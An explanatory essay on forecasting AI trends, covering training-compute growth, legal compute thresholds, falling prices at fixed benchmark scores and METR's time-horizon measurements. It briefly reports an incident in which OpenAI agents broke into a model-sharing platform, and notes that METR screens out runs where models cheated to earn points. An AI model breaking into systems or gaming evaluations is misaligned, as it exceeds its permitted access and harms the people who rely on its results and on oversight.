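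Estimates of training compute also depend on which operations are counted. Most compute used to go to pretraining, but developers now also use a lot of it for reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. Epoch AI estimated that compute for this reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. It started from a small base, probably under 10% of pretraining compute in the case of OpenAI's o1. Suppose it starts at 10% and grows tenfold in four months while pretraining compute stays constant. Total compute then rises 82%, from 1.1 units to 2, but a forecaster tracking only pretraining would see no growth. Nobody can keep up that pace for long, because reasoning training soon takes all of a company's chips. It therefore produces a single jump in total compute, and then its growth slows towards the growth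 rate of other compute.

### The 3.4-month doubling time

*AI and Compute*, published by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez at OpenAI in May 2018, gave the first famous estimate. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 (3.5 in the version first posted). The endpoints alone give nearly the same answer. Compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from September 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, which is 18.2 doublings in 61 months. A doubling time of 3.4 months means that *g* in the spacing formula was about 11.5 and each tenfold increase took just over 11 months.

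*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), a guest post for the research group AI Impacts, estimated when this growth would become unaffordable. Compute for the largest run was rising tenfold roughly every 0.97 years, while the price of compute fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. At that rate, a technology company willing to spend $20 billion on one experiment would reach its limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government would reach $200 billion in 5 to 6 years if it spent 1% of GDP, as it did at the peak of the Manhattan Project. Specialised chips that made compute a thousand times cheaper would extend the trend by another 3 to 4 years. Carey therefore estimated that the trend could last another 3.5 to 10 years.

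In one footnote, Carey treats 0.97 *years per tenfold increase* as 0.97 *tenfold increases per year*, the kind of error that Sevilla's case for OOMs per year would predict. With the correct conversion, compute was growing by 1.03 OOMs a year and cheaper hardware offset 0.08 to 0.25 of that, so costs rose tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years. The company limit becomes 3.5 to 4.2 years and the government limit 4.5 to 5.5. The error is small only because 0.97 is close to its reciprocal. With a tenfold time of two years, the same mistake would have overstated compute growth fourfold.

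OpenAI's Greg Brockman was more confident, telling a House committee that the company expected the trend to continue for another five years on proven hardware. Carey called this bold, since no private organisation could have afforded to keep pace by the end of that period.

Carey gives AlphaGo Zero's compute as 1,860 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations, so the total is 1.6 × 10^23. Doubling that every 3.4 months gives about 10^28 operations by April 2022, when Google announced PaLM. PaLM used 2.5 × 10^24 operations and was about the largest training run that any developer made public that year, so the extrapolation was too high by a factor of nearly 4,000. Even compared with GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training by August 2022 but did not release until March 2023, the extrapolation was too high by a factor of about a thousand.

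The 3.4-month doubling trend stopped around the time Amodei and Hernandez published it. GPT-3 came 31 months after AlphaGo Zero and used about twice as much compute, whereas the trend implied more than 500 times as much. Cost did not stop the trend, since spending was still far below the ceiling. Carey estimated that a single run in 2022 would cost about $20 billion if the trend continued, while OpenAI's Sam Altman put the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million. Carey had said that the limits were upper bounds and the trend might end sooner.

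Companies have since reached budgets on that scale, though not for single training runs. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. That is an annual rate of about twice Carey's $20 billion, but it covers everything the company does, including running its models for customers.

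Carey also used the trend to predict when a training run would use enough compute to simulate a human brain for eighteen years. On the median estimate Carey used, that would take 7 million petaflop/s-days, or 6 × 10^26 operations, and the trend would reach it within 3.5 years, by about the start of 2022. Grok 4 came close in July 2025, so the compute forecast was at least three and a half years early, whether or not the estimate is meaningful for intelligence.

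The error came from the choice of period. Compute did grow that fast from 2012 to 2017, but in those years researchers moved from a couple of graphics chips to hundreds or thousands of specialised ones, which they could do only once. Longer periods give a lower and more stable estimate. The record for training compute grew by a factor of about 5.0 a year both from AlexNet to PaLM and from AlexNet to Grok 4. Within the first of those periods, it grew by a factor of 11.5 a year up to AlphaGo Zero and only 1.8 a year from there to PaLM.

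### Epoch AI's estimates

Later estimates have been close to that long-run figure. In 2024, Sevilla and Edu Roldán estimated that training compute had grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used 4.6. The latest figure on Epoch AI's dashboard is 5 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. At 5 times a year, training compute increases tenfold every 17 months, and the confidence interval gives a range of 15 to 20 months.

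The latest figure probably describes the trend only up to around autumn 2025, although the dashboard was updated in November 2026. Epoch AI says the trend among top-five models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, which would take 5.7 years at 5 times a year. Both numbers are rounded, so the end date is rough, but it fits with how few developers have disclosed compute for their 2026 models.

Longer training runs may soon stop contributing to the growth in compute. Besides adding chips and buying better ones, developers have been making training runs about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. A run longer than about nine months probably isn't worthwhile, because the model would be out of date by the time it finished. On the current trend, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027 (the interval is 2025 to 2029). If run length then stopped growing and nothing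 else changed, compute growth would slow from 5 times a year to about 3.6 (5 / 1.4), and a tenfold increase would take nearly 22 months. Developers could make up the difference by using even more chips.

### The first model past each power of ten

A fitted line doesn't show when models actually crossed each power of ten in training compute. The table below lists the first language model released above each one.

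| Line | First language model past it | Release | Compute | Months since previous line | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | T5 (Google) | October 2019 | 4 × 10^22 | – | Google's figure; other models of that autumn were close |
| 10^23 | Meena (Google) | January 2020 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3 | Google's figure |
| 10^24 | Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | October 2021 | 0.9 to 1.2 × 10^24 | 21 | Disputed: the low estimate misses the line, and a later model would be first, PaLM (April 2022) at the latest |
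| 10^25 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 17 | Outside estimate |
| 10^26 | Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | about 4 × 10^26 | 23 | Outside estimate; OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came out the same month and may also have passed |
| 10^27 | None known by early December 2026 | | | 22 so far | Largest known run is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 |

The gaps between successive powers of ten in training compute are uneven, at 3, 21, 17 and 23 months, though their average of 16 months is close to the 17 that growth of 5 times a year would give. The gaps are more uneven when models of every kind are counted. AlphaGo Zero passed both 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP in October 2017, so the gap between those two thresholds is zero, and the next gap is four years.

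Much of the unevenness comes from overshoot. Developers release only a handful of big models, and each model's compute depends on its budget, so the first model to pass a power of ten may be well beyond it. T5 used four times as much compute as the 10^22 threshold. At a growth rate of 5 times a year, a fourfold increase takes about ten months, so a smooth trend through T5 would have crossed 10^22 ten months earlier, in late 2018. Adjusting every row this way (and taking the higher estimate for Megatron-Turing NLG) gives gaps of roughly 13, 21, 13 and 18 months. The longest gap is then about 1.6 times the shortest, down from seven times. The fitted line and its scatter are better evidence of whether growth is steady than the crossing dates, which are a noisy summary.

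The wait for a 10^27-operation training run looks long by this standard, since growth of 5 times a year from Grok 4 would have taken the record past that level around December 2025. In October 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* examined the delay. Each main GPT release had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. Another such increase would have put GPT-5 at about 10^27 operations, but Epoch AI estimated that it used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. One reason was the supply of chips. Josh You estimated that a 10^27 run would need at least 200,000 chips and probably more, when OpenAI had about 500,000 in total at the start of 2025 and needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments. The other reason was that reasoning training had turned out to be a cheaper way to improve a model. Josh You thought a hundredfold increase every two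 years was unrealistic, because capacity would have to grow tenfold annually, but that one every three years might be feasible. That would be growth of about 4.6 times a year, which is close to the ordinary trend.

Someone may also have already passed 10^27 operations without saying so. The RAND Forecasting Initiative runs a public forecasting question on whether any organisation will train a model with at least 10^27 operations before June 2027. Its rules give a developer's own statement precedence over Epoch AI's estimate, so a company could settle the question by disclosing its figure. A statement by Anthropic in December 2026 showed how much a developer's disclosure can change.

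### Anthropic's figures

In a statement on 4 December 2026 that also covered pretraining loss, Kaplan said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 training operations, and many used considerably fewer. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the totals include training after pretraining, so reinforcement learning is counted.

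The error probably comes from how outsiders estimate compute. When a developer has published too little to work from, Epoch AI infers a language model's training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of other models. This works if reaching a given score always takes about the same compute. If a developer's methods have improved faster than everyone else's, its models score as well as models trained with more compute, and the estimate comes out too high.

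An error that grows over time would also bias the growth rate. If estimates were right in 2020 but 3.3 times too high by 2026, the drift would add about 0.09 OOMs a year to the slope, enough to make true growth of 4.1 times a year look like 5 times. I have no evidence that the drift is that large, and Kaplan's statement covers only one company.

 

The records in the table belong mostly to other developers, so the crossings stand as they were.

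Estimators outside the company have started to adjust. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed guesses about model sizes, replied in the same thread. Nesov had put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations and now thinks they may have taken half as much hardware. The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov expects that the largest models of 2026 did pass 10^26. For the run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027, Nesov lowered the guess from 6 × 10^27 to about 1.5 × 10^27. If training compute grows 5 times a year, that fourfold cut equals about ten months of growth.

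### A fixed legal line on a rising trend

Training compute keeps growing, but several laws use fixed compute thresholds to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, applies to models trained with more than 10^26.

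GPT-4 passed the EU AI Act's training compute threshold in March 2023, before the Act became law. By August 2025, when the duties for models above the threshold took effect, the largest known training run had used 50 times that much compute. The same run had used five times the threshold in California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

The spacing formula also applies to developers behind the leader. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and every other developer's runs stay a constant fraction of its size, a developer whose runs are a tenth the size of the leader's crosses a given compute threshold 17 months after the leader. A developer at a hundredth crosses after 34 months, and one at a thousandth after 52. There are more developers at each tenfold step down, so the number of models above the threshold grows faster than the number of steps. By April 2025, two years after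 GPT-4, there were about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26.

Epoch AI has forecast how many notable models will have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It first projects the compute of each future year's largest training run from investment, chip performance per dollar and training time. It then assumes that the compute of that year's other notable models will be distributed below the largest run as in past years, and adds the number of models above 10^26 FLOP to a cumulative total.

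| Scenario | Cost of largest cluster in 2030 | Notable models released in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | about 80 | 528 |

In the median case, the count roughly doubles every year between 2027 and 2030. I think the conservative row is more informative, because the count still rises sixfold even though investment in the largest cluster levels off.

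 Followers keep arriving at a fixed line even after the leader has slowed down.

These numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI lowered its investment inputs after finding that they implied an unreasonably high power demand for 2030. It also counts all models built on one pretraining run as a single model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which was built on V3, are one entry. A law that counted every variant would cover more models. Kaplan's disclosure, however, suggests that the total for the start of 2027 may fall below the median, since most of a leading company's 2026 models are under the threshold.

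Many more models exceed lower compute thresholds. Epoch AI counted 11 models above 10^23 operations in 2020 and 81 by 2024. In May 2025 a broader search found at least 324, of which only 156 met its test for being notable.

### Lines that move

A regulator who wants a steady workload could set the threshold relative to the largest training run, for example by covering every model trained with more than a tenth of that run's compute. The threshold would then grow at the same rate as the largest run, and the number of models covered would depend on how crowded the frontier is, not on how fast compute grows. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the number of such models grows 11% a year and reaches 11 in 2030. The other two scenarios give 3 and 56 models, so the workload would stay steady only if the number of leading developers also stayed steady.

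The relative threshold has two drawbacks. It depends on the size of the largest run, which companies mostly keep secret, and an overestimate of that size raises the threshold for every model. It also releases models from scrutiny because a competitor has built something bigger. With Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 and GPT-4 would fall below it. Some of the 2026 Claude models that used "considerably less" than 10^26 might also fall below it, even though they were among the most capable in the world.

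A compute threshold meant to catch a certain level of ability has to fall over time, because better methods reach that level with less compute. Nesov guesses that techniques new in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three, so a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations would now take 10^26. In the thread, backslashN concludes that smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models, if they aren't already, which would be a problem for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips.

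Anthropic now supports a lower compute threshold, according to McCandlish's account in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. The company described 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish said that with a threshold of 10^26 alone, the rules had not covered the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. Because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most of them. McCandlish also argued that regulators should look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as at the size of single training runs.

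## Measuring how fast a fixed level of performance gets cheaper

The method for rising compute also works for falling prices, provided the product stays the same. AI models improve from year to year, so forecasters fix a level of performance, such as a score on a particular test, and track the lowest price of any model that reaches it.

1. Choose a benchmark and a score.
2. List the models that reach the score, with their release dates and prices.
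3. Working forward in time, keep only the models that undercut every earlier one.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of those record-low prices and convert its slope as for compute.

Epoch AI measured how fast the price of a fixed level of performance fell on six benchmarks in a 2025 study. One of the price records is for matching GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long, and usually charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. Epoch AI combined the two prices by assuming three tokens read for every one written.

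| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Price per million tokens | Fall from previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | $37.50 | – |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | $15.00 | 2.5-fold |
| 26 February 2024 | Mistral Large (Mistral) | $6.00 | 2.5-fold |
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | $0.50 | 12-fold |
| 10 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | $0.13 | 3.8-fold |
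| 13 December 2024 | Phi 4 (Microsoft) | $0.12 | 1.1-fold |

In a least-squares fit, the price falls by 1.63 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. That is about 42-fold a year, which Epoch AI reports as 40, or tenfold every 7.4 months.

### What moves the rate

The measured rate depends heavily on the choice of test and score. Across all its benchmarks and scores, Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The slowest trends include the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, which is based on six prices over 19 months. The fastest is the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, which is based on four prices, the fewest Epoch AI would accept, over seven months. The last of the four is for Phi 4, which cut the price from $2.19 to $0.12. The other three prices alone give a fall of about 32-fold a year.

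Noise in the scores can also change which models count as matching GPT-4. Claude 3 Haiku scored 33.0% on GPQA Diamond, the same as GPT-4, and Epoch AI puts the standard error of its own scores on this test at about 3 points. If Haiku had scored slightly lower, the price of matching GPT-4 would have stayed at $6.00 until mid-April and dropped below a dollar on 18 April instead of 4 March, with Meta's Llama 3 70B. The 33% threshold is also low, since guessing earns 25%.

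Reasoning models write many tokens before they answer, so an answer can be expensive even when each token is cheap. Epoch AI left these models out of the 2025 study for that reason. It also checked six trends in price per token against the full cost of running the test. In the largest disagreement, the price per token fell 400-fold per year, while the cost of running the test fell 200-fold.

Another option is to include the cost of failed attempts. *Cost-of-Pass*, a 2025 framework by Erol and colleagues, divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. A model that costs 2 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time costs 4 cents per correct answer, which can beat a more reliable model at 5 cents if checking answers is cheap. By this measure, the cost of complex quantitative tasks roughly halved every few months.

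### The 2026 estimate

Epoch AI's newer work counts the cost of every token a model uses. *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026) is the full version of the study that Roodman and Bye summarise. It reports that the cost of a fixed level of performance fell 13-fold a year on average, or tenfold every 10.8 months. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the five benchmarks are a mock AIME mathematics contest, FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond, chess puzzles and puzzles about unfamiliar games. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on the games.

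The 2026 average is well below the 2025 median of 50. Most of the 2025 trends were short, and each began when a model set a new record score, which is when prices fall fastest. The 2025 median also depended heavily on a period of unusually steep decline, since it rose to 200-fold when Epoch AI dropped the prices from before 2024. The tests and the treatment of tokens differ too, and it is unclear how much each difference contributes. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch, Mertens and colleagues, 2025) found a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year at fixed performance, which is closer to the 2026 average. It also found that the cost of running the newest frontier models was rising, so a buyer who always wants the best model may save nothing.

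Emberson and Roodman compared AI with four other technologies. The last column below applies the spacing formula to their annual rates.

| What got cheaper | Period | Annual fall | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed score | 2023–2026 | 13-fold | 0.9 years |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84-fold | 3.8 years |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51-fold | 5.6 years |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16-fold | 16 years |
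| US household electricity | 1892–1973 | 1.05-fold | 47 years |

Roodman and Bye compare the times in the last column when they call AI's fall four times faster than that of DNA sequencing. Dividing 13 by 1.84 gives about seven, but this is the ratio of one year's growth factors, and the ratio over two years would be different.

The comparison somewhat favors AI. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the computing series stops in 2001 and the electricity series in 1973. The AI series covers three years, while every other series averages over at least 24, including slow stretches. Emberson and Roodman also warn that developers may train models for the tests, which would lower the price of a given score without lowering the price of useful work. Nils Lehr, a reader of the summary, objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors' money rather than better technology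 may explain part of the fall. I don't think these problems close the four-to-one gap with DNA sequencing, but they do make the exact multiple doubtful.

### From 30 cents to four hundredths of a cent

Roodman and Bye's main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond after correcting for guessing, which means answering 81.25% of questions correctly. They estimate that OpenAI's o3 reached this score at the end of January 2025 for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

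Those rounded prices are 750-fold apart, but Roodman and Bye give the fall as 725-fold. A 725-fold fall over 18 months works out to 725^(12/18), or about 81-fold, per year. At that rate, a tenfold fall took about 6.3 months, compared with 10.8 months at the average rate. The actual period was slightly shorter than 18 months, so the actual rate was slightly higher.

Part of the difference arises because the cost of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. In Epoch AI's data, the cost falls 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) at that point and 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until rivals catch up, though Pplware notes that the study doesn't test this. If the rate declined evenly between these two figures, the cost would fall about 136-fold in the first 18 months, or 26-fold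 a year. That is twice the average but still leaves a factor of five unexplained.

The choice of endpoints probably explains much of the rest. The example starts with an expensive first model and ends with a release that set a record low price, so it compares the highest price with one just after a drop. The earlier GPT-4 record shows how much this can matter. By 3 March 2024, the price of matching GPT-4 had fallen 6.25-fold in just under a year, or 6.6-fold per year. One day later, with Claude 3 Haiku on sale, the same calculation gave 84-fold per year. When Phi 4 arrived in December, it gave 27-fold. The rate from a line fitted to all the records jumps less because it doesn't depend only on the first and last prices.

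Luna's answers must also have been very short. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* gives its launch prices as $1 per million tokens read and $6 per million written. At those prices, $0.0004 buys at most 67 written tokens, even ignoring the cost of reading the question. On the broader set of tasks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Luna cost $0.21 per task, about 500 times as much. A forecaster who used the science-test price for AI work in general would greatly underestimate its cost.

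### The cheapest model and the typical one

These rates apply to a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model the day it appears. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) instead measured how the whole list of posted prices changed at constant quality. Zhu estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores, then regressed log price on capability and month. The month effects show how the price of a given level of capability changed over time.

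From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell only about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes four and a half years. Tracking each model's own price from month to month, as official price statistics usually do, gives a fall of 7% a year, because developers rarely change a model's price after release.

On Zhu's measure, even the lowest listed price among models above the median capability of January 2025 fell only about 37% a year. Zhu priced tokens rather than answers, so the measure misses savings from shorter answers, and it covers a short period. Zhu also tried pricing completed tasks, but the token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's record-low costs. The result did not show whether the cost per task was rising or falling.

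The capability scale is another source of uncertainty. Six of the ten benchmarks that link Zhu's scale together showed signs that models had trained on the questions. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but in one version of the calculation it cut the estimated annual price decline from 59% to 32%. Holding quality constant requires knowing how far apart models are in capability, not just their order.

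### Prices drop on release days

Half of the total fall in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025. New models caused these drops, chiefly DeepSeek-R1 in February and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini in September, while the prices of existing listings hardly changed. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. Starting the measurement in February 2025 instead of January skips the first drop and lowers the annual rate of decline from 40% to about 35%.

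Price milestones therefore cluster in time. The table below compares the dates given by the line fitted to the GPT-4 record with the dates when a model passed each milestone.

| Price per million tokens | Fitted line gets there | A model gets there | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | Late August 2023 | 26 February 2024 | 6 months late |
| $1 | Early April 2024 | 4 March 2024 | 1 month early |
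| $0.10 | Mid-November 2024 | Not by early February 2025, when the data end | At least 11 weeks late |

The trend line puts the marks 7.4 months apart, but the first two were a week apart and the third had still not been reached 11 months later. Claude 3 Haiku alone took the price past $5, $2 and $1 on the same day.

Uneven gaps would appear even if progress were steady. Suppose the price falls 13-fold a year, but a model with a new record-low price comes out only every four months. The trend reaches successive tenfold price drops after 10.8, 21.5, 32.3 and 43.1 months. Buyers see each drop only at the next release, at 12, 24, 36 and 44 months, so the gaps are 12, 12 and 8 months. Someone looking at the last gap might wrongly conclude that progress had sped up.

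The example also shows that a fitted line reaches a given price before the actual price does. The line passes through the prices on release days and keeps falling between releases, while the actual price stays the same. If releases were evenly spaced, the average delay would be half the time between them.

### Giving a range of dates

A price forecast should therefore give a range that allows for both how fast the price falls and how long the wait for a release is. In the science-test example, another tenfold fall would take the cost from $0.0004 a question to $0.00004. If the cost falls at the average rate of 13-fold a year from Luna's launch in July 2026, it will reach that level around June 2027. The score is no longer new, however, and at the rate of 4.7-fold a year typical of a two-year-old level, the date is about January 2028. If the rate slows from its 18-month value to the two-year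 value, the date is late 2027.

Records in the GPT-4 series came about four months apart on average, so the late end of the range should be four months later. That makes the forecast "between June 2027 and May 2028, most likely around the end of 2027". It should also state the test, the score, and whether the price covers all tokens at list price. The late end should get more weight than the early end, because a model that already answers in a few dozen tokens can save little by writing less.

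## Testing whether the growth rate has stayed constant

The spacing formula applies one growth rate to every later milestone, so a forecaster has to check that the rate in the data has held steady. The price of AI has not fallen at a steady rate, since the cost of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. Capability is harder to judge, and most of the argument concerns METR's 50% time horizon. METR estimated in March 2025 that this horizon doubled about every seven months, and in November 2026 that it doubled about every 3.6 months. The estimate changed partly because progress sped up and partly because METR changed its tasks.

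### How METR measures a time horizon

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. It defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives slow outliers less weight than an ordinary average does. For times of 1, 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is about 2.5 hours and the ordinary average about 3.7.

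An AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR's staff look for runs in which the model earned the points by cheating. METR fits its S-shaped curve to the remaining results and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Suppose a model's curve has a slope of 0.6 and crosses 50% at five hours. Its predicted chance of success on a one-hour task is σ(0.6 × ln(5/1)) = σ(0.97), or 72%. On a 20-hour task it is σ(0.6 × ln(5/20)) = σ(−0.83), or 30%. The curve reaches 80% at about half an hour, so the model's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon. METR reports both horizons and finds that they grow at very similar rates.

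Human time works as a measure of difficulty because it predicts which tasks a model will fail. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported a strong relationship between human time and model success, but it holds only on average. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at roughly a third, always fails at another third and has mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that takes a freelancer or new hire two hours, and it would probably take less time for someone who knows the project.

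### How the tasks changed the trend

In January 2026 METR replaced its first task suite with a larger one. METR fitted the trend on both suites and got these doubling times, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Models released | First suite (170 tasks) | Second suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, with first-suite readings for the oldest models |
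| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

In both columns, later starting dates give shorter doubling times, which suggests that growth sped up. But the second suite also gives a shorter doubling time than the first for the same period. On the first suite, the interval for models since 2023 includes the long-run doubling time of 196 days, so a constant rate was still possible, but the second suite's interval excludes that figure. METR cautions against reading too much into such comparisons, because the intervals account for the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites share 155 tasks.

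METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid on the second suite, but 20% is how much the doubling time fell. The growth rate rose 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8 doublings per year.

The second suite made the trend steeper by lowering the estimated horizons of early models and raising those of recent ones. GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214. The estimated growth between them went from 26-fold to 61-fold, although neither model had changed. METR also switched to new software for running the tests, but that accounted for little of the difference. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and considers the second suite better.

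The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days partly because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the same old results set the early end of the trend line for both suites. METR found that the combined points fit a straight line slightly less well than before, which would happen if growth had sped up or if the two suites didn't quite match.

### Why readings above 16 hours were unreliable

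The second suite has 31 tasks that should take people at least eight hours, up from 14 in the first. METR timed people on only five of the 31 and relies on estimates for the rest. If the estimates are too high for only the longest tasks, they would mainly raise the measured time horizons of recent models and make progress look faster than it was. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, cites the reliance on estimates as one reason not to take the 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 literally.

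The best models also failed too few tasks, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide, so a few results could change an estimate substantially. For example, if all 31 long tasks took exactly eight hours and the curve's slope were 0.6, a model that solved 20 of them would have a horizon of about 22 hours, and one that solved 23 would have a horizon of about 47 hours.

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the current task suite. Lee had already concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artifact.

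*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, includes much longer tasks. It also includes more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update's doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, lies between the second suite's 131 and 89 days. This gives no sign that the doubling time was still shrinking in 2026, though the comparison is loose because the tasks changed. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons of 10, 100 and 1,000 hours would arrive a year apart.

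### Comparing the gaps between doublings

The simplest test of a constant rate is whether each doubling takes as long as the one before. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025, which looks like steady acceleration. However, the test is much less reliable over short periods, as five of METR's readings show.

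| Model | Release | Horizon, first suite (minutes) | Days per doubling since previous row | Horizon, second suite (minutes) | Days per doubling since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | – | 3.5 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 211 | 60 | 174 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 68 | 121 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 204 | 214 | 137 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 102 | 320 | 188 |

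From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the first suite shows progress at twice the previous pace and the second shows it slowing down. The readings are too uncertain to choose between them. On the second suite, the interval for GPT-5 runs from 117 to 480 minutes and the one for Opus 4.5 from 170 to 729. (These are the figures from January 2026. In March METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, and Opus 4.5 now stands at 293 minutes.)

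Measuring over more doublings reduces the relative effect of these errors. If each measurement could be off by a factor of two, or one doubling, and the errors are independent, the growth between two models is uncertain by about 1.4 doublings (√2). That is more than the growth itself when the models are one doubling apart, but a little under a quarter of it when they are six doublings apart.

### Fitting one line or two

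To check for a change in the growth rate, a forecaster can fit two lines to the logarithms of the readings, one before the suspected date and one after. Two lines will always fit past data at least as well as one, because their extra parameters can fit noise. A fairer test is to compare how well the one-line and two-line fits predict readings for models left out of the fitting.

We can try this with the readings from the second suite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet measured 60 minutes in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 came out nine months later. A doubling time of 196 days predicts 157 minutes for Opus 4.5, 131 days predicts 255, and 89 days predicts 508. The measured value was 320, with an interval of 170 to 729, so only the slowest trend's prediction falls outside that interval. Even this is weak evidence against the slowest trend, because the interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet extends up to 106 minutes. Starting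 from 106, the slowest trend predicts 278 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is within the measured interval.

Epoch AI ran a much fuller version of this test in April 2026. It fitted eight curves to the early data, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a fixed date. It measured how far each curve's predictions were from later models' results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their error over the next six months. Epoch AI did this for four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics tests and the WeirdML coding index.

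On every measure except WeirdML, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that bend steadily upwards predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the current rate.

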